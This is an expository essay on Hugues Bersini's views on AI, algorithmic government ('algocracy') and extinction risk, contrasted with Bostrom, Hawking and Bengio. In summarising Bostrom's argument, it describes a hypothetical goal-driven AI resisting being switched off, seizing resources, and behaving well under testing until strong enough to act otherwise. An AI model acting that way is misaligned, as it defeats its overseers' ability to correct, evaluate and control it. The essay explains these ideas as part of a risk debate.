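# Hugues Bersini's public views on superintelligence and existential risk from AI

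## Before 2017: Bersini's research and the first warnings about superintelligence

Hugues Bersini (born 1961) is a Belgian computer scientist, a professor at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB) and co-director of IRIDIA, the university's artificial intelligence laboratory. He also writes for the general public about computing, complex systems and, more recently, government by algorithm, the subject of his book *Algocratie*.

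The danger that AI might pose to humanity as a whole became a matter of wide public debate in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking told a mass audience that superintelligence could be an existential risk. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bersini had by then held his doctorate for twenty-five years. His research had included machines that learn and living systems that organise themselves, and both subjects are relevant to assessing the warnings.

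### Research on learning machines and living networks

Bersini earned his first engineering degree at ULB in 1983, held a European research grant at Ispra in Italy from 1984 to 1987, and completed a doctorate in engineering at ULB in 1989, according to IRIDIA's *Biography Hugues Bersini*. He has taught at the university since 1992 and runs the IRIDIA laboratory with Marco Dorigo. In *Hugues Bersini*, he lists the laboratory's fields as including biological networks and swarm intelligence, in which many simple agents together solve a problem that none could solve alone. By 2021 he had published about 300 papers and helped create FARI, a Brussels institute that works on public goods such as mobility and access to schools.

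Much of this work concerned control, which means keeping an industrial process in the state its operators want. A fuzzy controller uses rules such as "if the tank is rather hot, open the valve a good deal", where "rather hot" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A neural controller learns its responses from data. Bersini worked on adaptive versions of both. He also co-organised three European workshops on reinforcement learning between 1995 and 1997, according to Université Libre de Bruxelles' *Hugues Bersini*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward over time. The engineer chooses the reward, but the program finds its own way to earn it, and Bostrom later worried about extreme cases of this.

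Bersini took a second model of learning from the immune system. In the classical view, the immune system distinguishes the body's own molecules from foreign ones and attacks the foreign ones. In the network view, which the immunologist Niels Jerne proposed in 1974, antibodies also bind to one another, so the system stays active even when no microbe is present. This appeals to engineers because such a network regulates itself without a central controller. The University of York's list of Bersini's works includes "Immune Network and Adaptive Control" (1992) and a 1999 paper on the network's "double plasticity", which means that the network changes the amounts of its existing cell types and also recruits new types and drops old ones. An artificial counterpart would tune its connections and also add or remove units as it runs.

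His books for French readers address the same concerns more broadly. *Comment définir le vivant* is about how to define life. *Qu'est-ce que l'émergence ?* covers emergence, in which many simple units produce a complex behaviour that none of them has, as neurons do in a brain or ants in a colony. *De l'intelligence humaine à l'intelligence artificielle* goes from human to artificial intelligence. The older university biography, which predates a 2011 conference, already lists all three, so Bersini wrote them years before Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

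### Neural AI and symbolic AI

Neural AI learns patterns from data by adjusting the connections of an artificial neural network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes such a network as many simple units joined by weights, which stand in for the synapses between nerve cells. To train a network to recognise faces, engineers feed in a photograph, compare the network's output with the right name, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough photographs, the network can recognise people in pictures it has never processed, even though the program contains no definitions of facial features such as a nose.

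Symbolic AI reasons with explicit rules and concepts written by people. A program that contains Ohm's law, I = V/R, takes 12 volts and 4 ohms and returns 3 amperes, and anyone can see why from the formula. A neural network could learn to give roughly the same answer from thousands of measurements, but it would not contain the law as a formula, and its answers might be wrong for voltages far from those in its data.

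In *Retour vers demain*, the text of a talk for audiences in four French cities, Bersini (2023) asks why a network meant to predict a current should have to relearn Ohm's law. He calls learning systems "unconscious" AI and rule-based systems "conscious" AI. The terms describe how the systems work and don't imply that any machine is aware. He compares them to the fast, automatic thinking and the slow, deliberate thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished in people. He points out that the rivalry between the two approaches is as old as the field. The 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, included early neural networks and a program that taught itself draughts, alongside reasoning programs such as the General Problem Solver.

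Bersini criticizes neural AI mainly for failing to provide understanding. He imagines a physicist who fills the world with cameras and trains a deep network on the footage until it predicts the next moment perfectly. Physicists would then have a prediction, he says, but would understand the world no better. He also argues that learning from raw data often just moves bias from the programmer to the data, where people are less likely to notice it. He still sees a use for neural networks. In his view, they work better when engineers build known laws into them beforehand, and scientists may find new things to study inside them.

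### Francisco Varela on life and mind

IRIDIA's biography names the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela (1946–2001) as one of Bersini's main scientific inspirations. Varela asked what makes a living thing a single thing. He and the biologist Humberto Maturana answered that it is autopoiesis, or self-production. A bacterium, for example, is a network of chemical reactions that makes the molecules, including those of its membrane, that keep the network running. In *Patterns of Life*, Varela (1997) concluded that there cannot be a "disembodied theory of life", and that simulations can help biologists but cannot reconstitute what they simulate. He took a similar view of the mind. His enactivism treated cognition as inseparable from action, as Świątczak (2019) explains in *Francisco Varela's Vision of the Immune System*, and so opposed the classical view that the mind works on inner representations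 of an outer world. In *The Emergent Self* he described neurons as acting on each other through a loop of sensory and motor surfaces. On this account, a mind is something a living body does in its surroundings, and it cannot be extracted and run elsewhere like a program.

Bersini and Varela worked together. Varela and Paul Bourgine edited *Toward a Practice of Autonomous Systems* (1992), the proceedings of the first European conference on artificial life, which included two of Bersini's papers. *Analysis of immune network dynamical system model* cites a joint article by Calenbuhr, Bersini, Stewart and Varela in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*. After Varela's death, Bersini wrote a tribute titled "Self-Assertion versus Self-Recognition" (2002), a contrast drawn from the immunology they had both worked on.

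There is too little evidence to conclude that Bersini doubts machine minds because Varela did. Varela's remark about simulation concerned life, and the proceedings he edited also contain work on real robots, which do have bodies of a sort. When Bersini discusses machine understanding in *Retour vers demain*, he turns to other thinkers. He retells the American philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a prisoner who knows no Chinese answers notes in Chinese by looking up the symbols in an enormous manual. The neighbour in the next cell is sure that the prisoner speaks the language. In Bersini's retelling, Searle concludes that manipulating symbols does not lead directly to meaning, which comes from experience and from having a body.

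Bersini also recalls that the first book on AI he read, more than forty years earlier, used Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Wittgenstein to show the limits of rule-based AI, which had no body and no grip on the world. He says neural network researchers responded with their learning networks and sensorimotor systems. So in his account, the lack of a body is mainly a problem for symbolic AI. He takes from Searle the lesson that stupid algorithms can produce very sophisticated behaviour, which does not imply a limit on what machines might do.

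### Bostrom's argument

Wilks (2019), in a lecture on the dangers of AI, traces the worry about machines that outstrip people to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine". Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a still better one. In *Retour vers demain*, Bersini instead writes that Turing already glimpsed how distant, and doubtless unreachable, brilliance like his own would be for the machine. "Glimpsed" suggests that Bersini agrees, but he makes the remark in passing, and later in the same talk he says that we already live in the age of computer "super-intelligence", evidently using the word more loosely than Bostrom does.

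For Bostrom a superintelligence is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", in the 1997 definition that the Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* quotes. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, starts from the claim that nothing makes the human level a natural stopping place. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of the time ran at some two billion cycles, and engineers can enlarge or copy a machine in ways that no one can enlarge or copy a brain. Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as a ratio:

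dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the design effort put into it ("optimization power") and R is the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). If the machine does the design work itself, O may grow in proportion to I. In that case, intelligence grows exponentially if R stays constant, but only linearly if R also rises in proportion to I because each advance is harder than the last. Much of the dispute over a sudden leap to superintelligence is about how R behaves, which the formula does not specify.

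Bostrom next introduces the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very capable machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach, calculate digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom argues that its intelligence would not necessarily lead it to give up such a silly goal, because it could know what people think of paperclips and have no reason to care, unless someone had built that concern into it. The thesis is about what is possible and does not establish that the machines people build will have strange goals.

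The next step in Bostrom's argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, including staying in operation, keeping their present goals, improving their own thinking and acquiring resources. Suppose the machine that computes pi has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its target if it keeps running and a 10 per cent chance if someone unplugs it. If reaching the target is its only goal, it has a reason to prevent the unplugging, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it compute more digits. A machine whose only goal was to switch itself off would be an exception, but Bostrom needs the pattern to hold only for most goals.

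Bostrom concludes from these steps that a machine far more capable than people, with a goal that leaves out what they value, would have reasons to take the resources they live on and to stop them from interfering, and that it might be able to do both. He adds that testing may not expose the problem, since a machine that is still weak has good reason to behave well until it is strong. In the interview chapter *Nick Bostrom*, he describes the danger as a machine "very competently pursuing an objective that differs from what we really want", and sets aside the idea that it would hate its makers or become conscious and rebel. Searle's example of the prisoner does little to counter this argument, because a system that understood nothing, in Searle's sense, could still plan and act well enough to do harm. To answer Bostrom, one would have to show that the lack of a living body limits what a machine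 can accomplish, which is a stronger claim than that it limits what a machine can mean.

### Musk, Hawking and the first responses

In August 2014, Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October, he guessed that AI was probably the greatest threat to human existence and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some national or international oversight (Gènéthique, 2014). In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", as quoted by Dazed. He reasoned, much as Good had, that such a machine could redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up. Dowe (2014), in *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?*, explains that the interview touched on Hawking's new communication software, which predicted his next word from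 his earlier ones, much as a phone does. Hawking thought such primitive AI very useful.

These short public remarks add little to the argument beyond the standing of the men who made them. Hawking was more precise a year later, in an exchange that Tegmark (2015) published in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Answering a teacher who complained of having the same "Terminator conversation" with every class, Hawking said the risk came from AI's competence rather than malice, which is Bostrom's position.

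Specialists disagreed about the book. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, found it uneven but thought it had shown that researchers could no longer ignore the subject. Wilks suspects that science fiction helped to revive the idea, which may be true but would not make the reasoning wrong. A later sceptical essay, Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024), credits Bostrom more than any other author with making concern about AI safety respectable, but objects that every one of a great many things would have to go wrong for the catastrophe to happen. The objection has force if the failures are independent, but less if one capable system causes them all, as in Bostrom's scenario.

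In *Superintelligence* (2015), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that Bostrom treats a mind as a maximiser of reward, as in reinforcement learning. He contrasts this with Weaver and Veitas's "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind organises itself through constant exchange with its environment and its goals change as it develops. If advanced AI worked this way, the example of a machine with the fixed goal of making paperclips would be a poor guide to its behaviour, though a machine whose goals drift is not obviously safer. Bersini had worked on both reward-driven learning, at the European workshops, and self-organising networks, in his immunology research.

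## 2017 to February 2023: Bersini's case for government by algorithm

Between 2017 and early 2023, Bersini wrote that he thought people were already losing control of the world, and he proposed software as part of the remedy. He put environmental, economic and social dangers first, while Bostrom's readers argued about machines that might escape human control. He made his case in a short essay, before the Belgian parliament, and in a book and lectures on what he came to call algocracy.

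### A benevolent Big Brother

Bersini's essay *Big Brother is driving you* is subtitled "brief reflections of an obtuse computer scientist on the society to come". It came out in 2017, according to the Académie royale de Belgique's *Catalogue des éditions 2018* (2018), and began as a contribution to a lecture series on responsibility in complex systems, "Towards a society without an author". Bersini later revised it for a second edition.

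The publisher's summary of Bersini (2019), *Big Brother is driving you*, outlines his argument. According to the summary, the world is growing more complex while ecological, economic and social threats multiply, and only computing can provide the solutions. Every kind of information is now digital, there are more ways to connect, and any object can be a computer, so software could take complete charge of public goods. Soon nobody will be able to ride public transport without paying. Sensors will keep energy use low, nobody will be able to default on a contract, and predictive algorithms will prevent crime. Because the threats are urgent, people will agree to hand society over to a "benevolent" Big Brother, a kinder version of the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Forbidden acts will become impossible, and deprivation will replace punishment. The summary ends with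 the question of whether we really want this, so it reads as much as a forecast with reservations as a recommendation.

Speed limits illustrate the difference between preventing offences and punishing them. Today a driver can break the limit, and the police may impose a fine afterwards. A car with a built-in limiter could not go too fast, so nobody would have to catch offenders, and rich drivers could no longer treat the fine as a price worth paying. But a driver taking a dying passenger to hospital could not speed either, unless the programmers had foreseen the case, whereas a court can consider an excuse that legislators never anticipated.

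Preventing crime by prediction is harder to defend than a gate that stops fare dodgers, because the software has to act on people who have not yet done anything. In an invented example, 100 out of 100,000 people will commit a serious offence in the coming year. A program flags 95 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, which is 999 people. About 91 per cent of the 1,094 people flagged would have done nothing, and if deprivation replaces punishment, it falls mostly on them. Errors can also affect some groups more than others. The Sénat de Belgique's *Les retombées, les opportunités, les potentialités et les risques* (2019), a report on the digital society, cites COMPAS, a program that American judges use to help decide sentences and parole. It too often rated black people who did not reoffend as high risks.

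### The Senate slides of 2018

Bersini took his argument to both houses of parliament in 2018. A working group of the Chamber of Representatives heard him on 6 March, according to Lijnen's *L'impact de l'agenda robonumérique* (2019). In September he spoke to the Senate, with slides titled "Algorithmic governance: for the people, by the people".

In those slides, *La gouvernance algorithmique*, Bersini (2018) starts from growing complexity and loss of control, lists environmental, economic and social threats, and adds that people all over the world distrust politicians. He sets four opportunities against these problems: "superintelligent" computing, computing that is present everywhere, collaborative computing, and an "invasion" of algorithms. He then describes restrictions of freedom that people accept and that benefit everyone, with examples from public transport, energy use, smart contracts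 (programs that carry out agreements automatically), predictive policing, and access to education and information. He suggests running these on a blockchain, a record with copies on many computers, which he calls incorruptible because no single party controls it.

He does not define "superintelligent". His slide on the "extraordinary predictive power" of algorithms shows a recurrent neural network, which processes items in sequence, scoring what to recommend next. As in *Retour vers demain*, he probably means something far less capable than Bostrom does. His list of threats also omits AI, but this is weak evidence about his view of extinction risk, because his subject was what governments could do with existing software. Two weeks before Bersini's hearing, the engineer Bram Vanderborght had addressed the risk more directly at the Chamber. He told members that robots do not aim to dominate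 humanity, but warned them about the global monopolies that use AI.

Bersini shared the worry about monopolies. He wanted to take back power from Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, which he thought concentrated talent, technology and data. He proposed open data as a remedy for the concentration of data. One slide pairs "Big Brother" with "mass surveillance", this time without the word "benevolent".

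His recommendations are mostly about who writes the software. He wants to train citizens and those who govern them in digital matters, and to "infiltrate" government with as many neutral experts as possible, chosen for their standing among their peers. Public algorithms should be completely transparent, on the model of GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and propose changes to each other's work. The experts, citizens drawn by lot, and elected officials would develop these algorithms together, with the officials settling ideological conflicts.

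Publishing the code works best for symbolic AI. If a program assigns school places by distance and then by lottery, anyone who can read the code can find the rule and object to it. With neural AI, a citizen could download the code and millions of weights and still not understand them. In the same slides, Bersini praises the predictive power of neural networks and demands total transparency, but he does not explain how to have both.

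Much of his presentation reappears in the Senate's report of March 2019. The senators describe some algorithms as padlocks on behaviour that a government can impose for the common good. Their list of uses follows Bersini's slide almost word for word, though the passage does not name him. One example is a smart grid, an electricity network that matches consumption to supply. If most power comes from solar panels, a household may no longer be able to do its laundry whenever it likes. The Senate also wants AI to stay in an advisory role and leave the final decision to humans. This is compatible with padlocks if people decide once, when they write the rule, and the software applies it from then on, as Bersini's proposals seem to assume. If a person had to approve every use of a padlock, the two demands would conflict, because the software would only be giving advice.

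### One cost function for a trip

His most concrete example is Joynjoyn, a start-up whose app plans trips across several kinds of transport. Bersini says it reconciles personal interest and social harmony in a single cost function, a formula that scores each possible trip so that the software can pick the one with the lowest score. The function includes fares, fuel, parking fines, hills, weather, congestion, accident risk and pollution. He gives no figures, so the ones below are invented.

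Suppose a car trip costs the traveller 20 units in time, money and effort, and costs everyone else 15 units in pollution and congestion. The same trip by tram costs the traveller 28 units and everyone else 3. The total cost is

C = P + wS

where P is the personal cost, S is the social cost, and w is the weight that the formula gives to the social cost. The car then costs 20 + 15w and the tram 28 + 3w. The tram wins when 12w is greater than 8, which means when w exceeds 2/3.

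| Weight w | Car | Tram | Recommended trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 28 | Car |
| 1/2 | 27.5 | 29.5 | Car |
| 2/3 | 30 | 30 | Tie |
| 1 | 35 | 31 | Tram |

The same numbers show why Bersini might want more than advice. Imagine 1,000 commuters who share the social costs equally. If they all drive, each bears 35 units of cost, 20 personal and 15 social. If they all take the tram, each bears only 31. But a single driver who switches gives up 8 units of convenience and gets back only 0.012, a thousandth of the 12 units that the switch saves the group. So each commuter has a reason to ignore the app and hope that the others follow it. A rule that binds everyone could leave each of them better off, which is presumably what Bersini means by restrictions that people accept.

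Someone still has to set w, and data can't determine the right value. Left to themselves, many travellers would choose zero. The senators accuse the navigation app Waze of doing roughly this when it sends traffic down quiet streets to save its users time, without asking the residents. A company might choose whatever value keeps its customers. Experts can estimate how much pollution a trip causes, but how much convenience a person should give up to avoid it is a political question. In Bersini's division of labour, that question would seem to belong to the elected officials, perhaps after the citizens drawn by lot have discussed it. Even the seemingly neutral choice of setting w at 1, so that a burden on others counts as much as a burden on oneself, requires someone to decide how many units a minute's delay or a gram of soot is worth.

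The personal units also vary from person to person. For a traveller with a bad knee, the tram might count as 40 units instead of 28, and it would then be the better choice only if w exceeded 5/3. A formula that uses the average traveller's figures treats that person unfairly, but using the right figures requires data about the knee. Making the software fairer to individuals therefore means collecting more data about them, which brings back the surveillance that Bersini warned of. A formula that leaves out something people value fails in the same way as the single-minded machine in Bostrom's argument, though on a far smaller scale, and a city can correct its formula the following week.

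### *Algocratie* and Citicode

Bersini calls government by algorithm "algocracy" (*algocratie* in French). Other French-language writers use the word as a warning. In *Algocratie, la tyrannie des algorithmes*, Grimonpont (2022) argues that people have let private platforms organise their social, political and cultural life, and calls for resistance. Magos, in *Résister à l'algocratie*, applies the word to algorithms that make decisions without human intervention, and worries most about care and education. Bersini treats algocracy as something a democracy could shape. In the subtitle of his book *Algocratie* (2023), which has a preface by the French entrepreneur Gilles Babinet, he asks whether we are going to give power to the algorithms, wording that presents the transfer of power as a human choice.

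On 22 February 2023 he gave a lecture on the same subject at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Morocco. In Samia Erraji's summary of the lecture, *Algocratie* (2023), he distinguishes algorithms that advise people from algorithms that constrain them. His examples include GPS navigation, Netflix recommendations, banks' assessments of their customers, and the management of vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. A driver can ignore the GPS and a viewer can ignore Netflix, but a customer whom the bank's software rejects may not get the loan. Advice can also constrain people indirectly. When thousands of drivers follow the same advice, the residents of the street they drive through have to live with the result, whether or not they use the app.

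Citicode is his proposal that citizens help write and design the algorithms that govern them. He hopes this would prevent misuse and make the algorithms more legitimate. The vaccination example suggests how it might work. When doses are scarce, a program has to rank people, and someone must decide whether a 50-year-old nurse comes before a healthy 70-year-old. A panel of citizens can debate that without knowing how to program. Programmers would then turn the panel's decision into code, and the panel could test it on made-up cases to check that it ranks people as intended. The Sénat de Belgique cites a precedent in Boston. By its account, citizens drawn by lot helped decide on access to schools and snow clearing there, under an initiative called Code for America. The senators thought local government was the right scale for such experiments.

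Bersini can try out some of these ideas at FARI, the Brussels institute he helped to create. ULB and its Dutch-speaking counterpart, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, run it to help citizens, politicians and non-profit organisations with local problems. Bersini is its lead scientific adviser, and its profile of him, *Hugues Bersini*, lists epidemics, access to jobs and the energy transition among the institute's concerns.

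Bersini still favoured constraint after the book. The Merode's *Coding the future of planetary governance*, the announcement of a talk he was to give in December 2025, mentions personal carbon accounts managed by algorithms. In such schemes, each person typically has an emissions allowance, and purchases such as fuel or flights draw on it. If the software refuses a purchase once the allowance runs out, it constrains people in just the way foreseen in the 2017 essay.

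### Dieux's objection

The jurist Xavier Dieux spoke in the same lecture series as Bersini, and the Académie royale de Belgique published his *L'Empire des Choses* (2017) as the next volume after Bersini's essay. He thinks the law could absorb regulation by algorithm easily enough, because he sees law as merely an instrument of the political and economic system that uses it. But he argues that such regulation becomes politically dangerous if a community of experts seizes power, if public debate dries up, if calculation replaces choices about what kind of society people want, and if individual freedom becomes a secondary value. He asks what good it would do to save a planet that had banned all freedom to dissent.

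Bersini's proposals answer part of this criticism, whether or not he had Dieux in mind. Citizens drawn by lot and elected officials would share power with the experts, and open code would give the public something specific to debate. But the experts would keep an advantage, because they would understand the code best and explain the options to everyone else. Bersini also wants as many of them in government as possible. The charge about calculation is harder to answer. People can debate the value of w, but only after agreeing to express convenience, clean air and safety in the same units.

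Dissent is the hardest problem for Bersini. Today, a passenger who thinks a fare is unjust can refuse to pay it, accept the fine and put the case to a judge, and people have sometimes changed bad laws by breaking them openly. A gate that nobody can cheat takes that option away, even if a well-run panel of citizens designed it. The panel could add an override for emergencies and have a court review each use, which would help the driver on the way to hospital but not someone who rejects the rule itself. Bersini acknowledges in his slides that such systems restrict freedom, and he justifies them by saying that people accept the restrictions, but that does not justify imposing them on people who don't.

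## March 2023 to December 2026: the extinction warnings and Bersini's response

A month after Bersini's lecture in Morocco, large numbers of researchers who build AI began to warn the public about it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A week later Mila (2023), an AI institute in Montreal, announced that its founder Yoshua Bengio had signed, along with several hundred other leading figures in AI and technology. Bengio's research helped to create modern neural AI, so his signature carried more weight on technical questions than Musk's.

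The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published the extinction statement on 30 May. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too. Unlike the pause letter, which asked laboratories to do something specific, the extinction statement proposed no measures, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it.

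Marco Dorigo, who runs IRIDIA with Bersini, signed the pause letter. In *Fascinante, l'IA va bouleverser la recherche et la société !*, an article for the magazine of Belgium's research fund, Ruidant (2023) asked him why. Dorigo said AI could be dangerous if nobody controlled it, but he thought it fairly illusory to try to block its development. He saw the letter as a way to alert the press, and through it politicians and the public. He thought the real question was whether society should let AI develop with no brakes or control, and he expected international agreement on that to be difficult. He therefore signed a demand he did not expect anyone to meet, and other signatories may have done the same, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many researchers believed in a pause. Ruidant did not interview Bersini, whose views cannot be inferred from Dorigo's signature.

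### "Threatened with extinction"

In *Retour vers demain*, his slides and the published summaries of his later talks, Bersini never says whether AI could drive humanity extinct. He uses the word "extinction" once, near the end of *Retour vers demain*, where he writes that people live in an age of computer super-intelligence and connected objects, and that this age is "threatened with extinction".

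A page earlier, Bersini lists the storm clouds he has in mind: recurring economic crises, exploding inequality, global warming, environmental damage, worsening housing, the energy transition, intensive farming, divisions between communities, and terrorism. AI isn't on the list, though out of context the remark looks like a warning about it. The heading above the list calls AI the "ultimate recourse" in a world that has become too complex for flesh-and-blood rulers to manage alone.

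He gave the talk in Lille, Nantes, Le Havre and Angers between 16 May and 13 June. If the year was 2023, as seems likely, he was in Le Havre on the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement, which listed AI among the great dangers. Bersini instead saw AI as one of the remedies.

AI could be both. Suppose, with invented figures, that other threats carry a 10 per cent chance of a global catastrophe this century, that AI would cut this to 5 per cent, and that AI would bring an independent risk *a* of its own. The total risk with AI is then

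1 − 0.95 × (1 − a)

This is lower than 10 per cent only if *a* is below about 5.3 per cent. Bersini argues for the first effect, the reduction in other risks, but does not discuss the size of *a*, the subject of Bengio's warnings.

The sum also treats AI as a single thing that a society either has or lacks. The programs in Bersini's 2018 proposals, which would plan trips or manage electricity, were very different from the systems the pause letter addressed. A city could have built all of them during the proposed six-month pause. For a trip planner, *a* is practically zero, so Bersini's case is easy to make.

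Bersini's argument gets harder to make as his ambitions for AI grow. In *Retour vers demain*, he says that AI's algorithms can plan and test alternative futures, collect and store vast amounts of data, build predictive models from it, optimise the options, and finally take control of people's lives and guide them towards more social harmony, in a preserved and peaceful world. A system that could do all this would need the abilities that, in Bostrom's argument, make a wrongly chosen goal dangerous.

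Bersini presents this transfer of control as a benefit and does not repeat the 2017 summary's closing question of whether people really want it. Some of the passage may be showmanship. He wrote the text for TGS France, an accounting and consulting group, and in the same passage he calls AI an "infallible doctor" and an irreproachable driver. A few pages earlier, he had called deep learning, the kind of neural AI behind most recent successes, an "obese parrot" obsessed with plagiarism.

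### Machines that never stop to ask

Bersini comes closest to warning about losing control of AI in a part of the talk headed "Let us be wary of unconscious AI". By unconscious AI he means neural AI, which he says gains autonomy every day, every hour, every microsecond.

His explanation draws on an idea from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. People carry out most routines without thinking, until an obstacle, a sudden choice or a mistaken expectation interrupts them. Bersini calls these interruptions "ruptures". A rupture triggers conscious thought, which is slower but can break a problem into parts, compare it with similar ones and find a way round. Neural AI, he says, is getting better at avoiding ruptures, so it never examines its own behaviour or requests human expertise. He finds it paradoxical that complicated and unfamiliar situations force people to deliberate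 but lead AI engineers to rely even more on learning from data.

If a police officer waves cars the wrong way down a one-way street, a human driver hesitates, guesses that there has been an accident, and follows the officer. A neural network that steers a car produces a command at every instant, and nothing in the basic design makes it stop because a scene is strange. Engineers can add a check that makes the car pull over and call a person if the network gives its best action a probability below, say, 0.8. The check misses cases where the network gives the wrong action a probability of 0.99, which can happen when a scene is unlike anything in the training data.

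Bersini uses "autonomy" to mean that the machine works without human expertise. He does not suggest that it has aims of its own or would resist being switched off, as Bostrom's machine might. In his account, people lose influence because nobody consults them. The two problems could still make each other worse, since people who no longer understand a system or help run it would be slow to notice that it was pursuing something they did not want.

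Bersini also tells two stories about how easily machines fool people. In the first, a program with access to every message ever sent answers each question with the most common reply. Asked "How are you?", it returns "Not bad, and you?" It might pass for a person, although he admits that asking what day it is would expose it. The second story is about ELIZA, a program of a few hundred lines that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It played a psychotherapist, mostly by turning patients' statements back into questions. By Bersini's account, most of the patients believed they were talking to a real therapist, which disturbed Weizenbaum so much that he devoted most of his later thinking to computing's effects on society and to human credulity.

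Bersini does not argue that people who see a future tyrant in a chatbot are repeating the mistake of those who saw a mind in ELIZA. That would be a weak argument against the extinction warnings, because these stories, like Searle's prisoner, concern what a machine understands, not what it can do. The parrot comparison also has a limit, as Bersini's own text shows. He says that neural AI learns either from records of what people have done or by trial and error, and he calls AI the best player of chess and go. A program that learns go by playing against itself does not plagiarise human games.

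### The "great replacement"

Bersini's wording about neural AI grew sharper over these years. In *The two AI*, slides for an event held by the Belgian research network Belnet, Bersini (2017) had compared an AI that "learns and performs" with one that "thinks and understands". His examples were noughts and crosses, self-driving cars and translation.

For the car, Bersini wrote out the mathematics of control theory. The engineer describes how the car's state x changes when the controls u act on it:

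dx/dt = F(x, u)

The state might be the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and the control might be the angle of the steering wheel. The engineer looks for a rule, u\* = K(x, t), that minimises the total of deviation and steering effort over time. The rule brings the car back to its lane without jerking the wheel. Another engineer can inspect both F and the quantity that the rule minimises.

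The translation slide has a French joke about the effects of a plate of beans. It plays on *Le train sifflera trois fois* ("The train will whistle three times"), the French title of the western *High Noon*, and *arrière-train* ("backside"). The English version on the slide turns the beans into "beams" and has "my hindquarters whistle three times", losing the film reference. In *Retour vers demain*, Bersini still complained that such translations were dry and lacked nuance. But mistakes made by 2017 software are poor evidence of what later systems can do.

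Bersini was the first speaker after the introduction at a Brussels seminar called "Artificial intelligence, friend or foe?", which the Arenberg Foundation's *Past activities* dates to 25 March 2024. The programme, Fondation d'Arenberg's *L'Intelligence Artificielle amie ou ennemie?* (2024), lists his talk under a more dramatic title, "The great replacement: when neural AI devours everything in its path". "The great replacement" is the name of a far-right conspiracy theory about immigration, which Bersini was presumably borrowing as a provocation.

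What neural AI was devouring is unclear from the title. Other speakers that afternoon had titles about an "apocalypse" of jobs and about AI already being at war, so Bersini could have meant workers, or people in general. Given his earlier complaints, he may well have meant symbolic AI, which neural AI had largely displaced in research and industry. If so, the talk would have been about the loss of programs that people can understand, a serious problem for his plans for government but much less serious than human extinction.

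### Bengio and Bersini at FARI

Bengio repeated his warnings in November 2024 at the annual conference of FARI, Bersini's institute. FARI's *AI, a Public Good?* (2024) lists both men as speakers and gives Bengio the last keynote of the first day. According to Avci and Jousset (2024), in *Summary FARI Brussels Conference 2024*, Bengio warned about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He called for more democratic oversight, international cooperation to prevent an arms race, and safety measures built into hardware. A chip might, for example, report how it is being used, so that inspectors could check whether a company was training a prohibited system. Avci and Jousset record no response from Bersini.

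Bersini gave the closing talk at the next conference, on 17 November 2025, as a farewell to FARI. Hannaert and Jousset (2025), in *AI, Robots, & Us*, report that he warned of a growing fusion of algorithmic and political power, which could weaken democratic oversight and concentrate control if unchecked. He wanted people to treat the algorithms that govern daily life as commons, shared resources that a community manages for itself. A mix of experts, citizens and officials, much like the one in his 2018 slides, would design and oversee these algorithms. His examples were vaccination systems and QR codes during the COVID-19 pandemic, school admissions, transport in Brussels, and local energy communities, in which neighbours produce and share electricity.

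Bersini and Bengio both wanted democratic oversight of AI and worried about who would control it. But Bersini's remedy works best for software that a public authority commissions and can rewrite. A panel of citizens in Brussels can change how the city allocates school places, though it has no say over a model that a company trains in California. International agreements and chip inspections would matter for that kind of model.

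Bersini's commons proposal would also need a rule about which systems to open. Publishing a school admissions program protects the public, because parents can object and the city can correct it. But if a company publishes the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon, it could endanger the public, and it cannot take the weights back once other people have copied them.

Bersini's fear about power is related to the extinction debate because a worldwide regime that used algorithms to make opposition permanently impossible would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Hannaert and Jousset's summary describes only the erosion of democratic oversight, which a society could notice and reverse.

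During audience questions, Bersini also raised the environmental impact of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and urged people to use them sparingly. This was at least a change of emphasis from *Retour vers demain*, where he had presented AI as a way to deal with global warming. The two positions are compatible if he wants small programs that save energy and fewer large ones that consume it. He and the signatories of the pause letter might then agree to limit some of the same systems, for very different reasons. Their objection, unlike his, would still apply to a model that ran entirely on clean energy.

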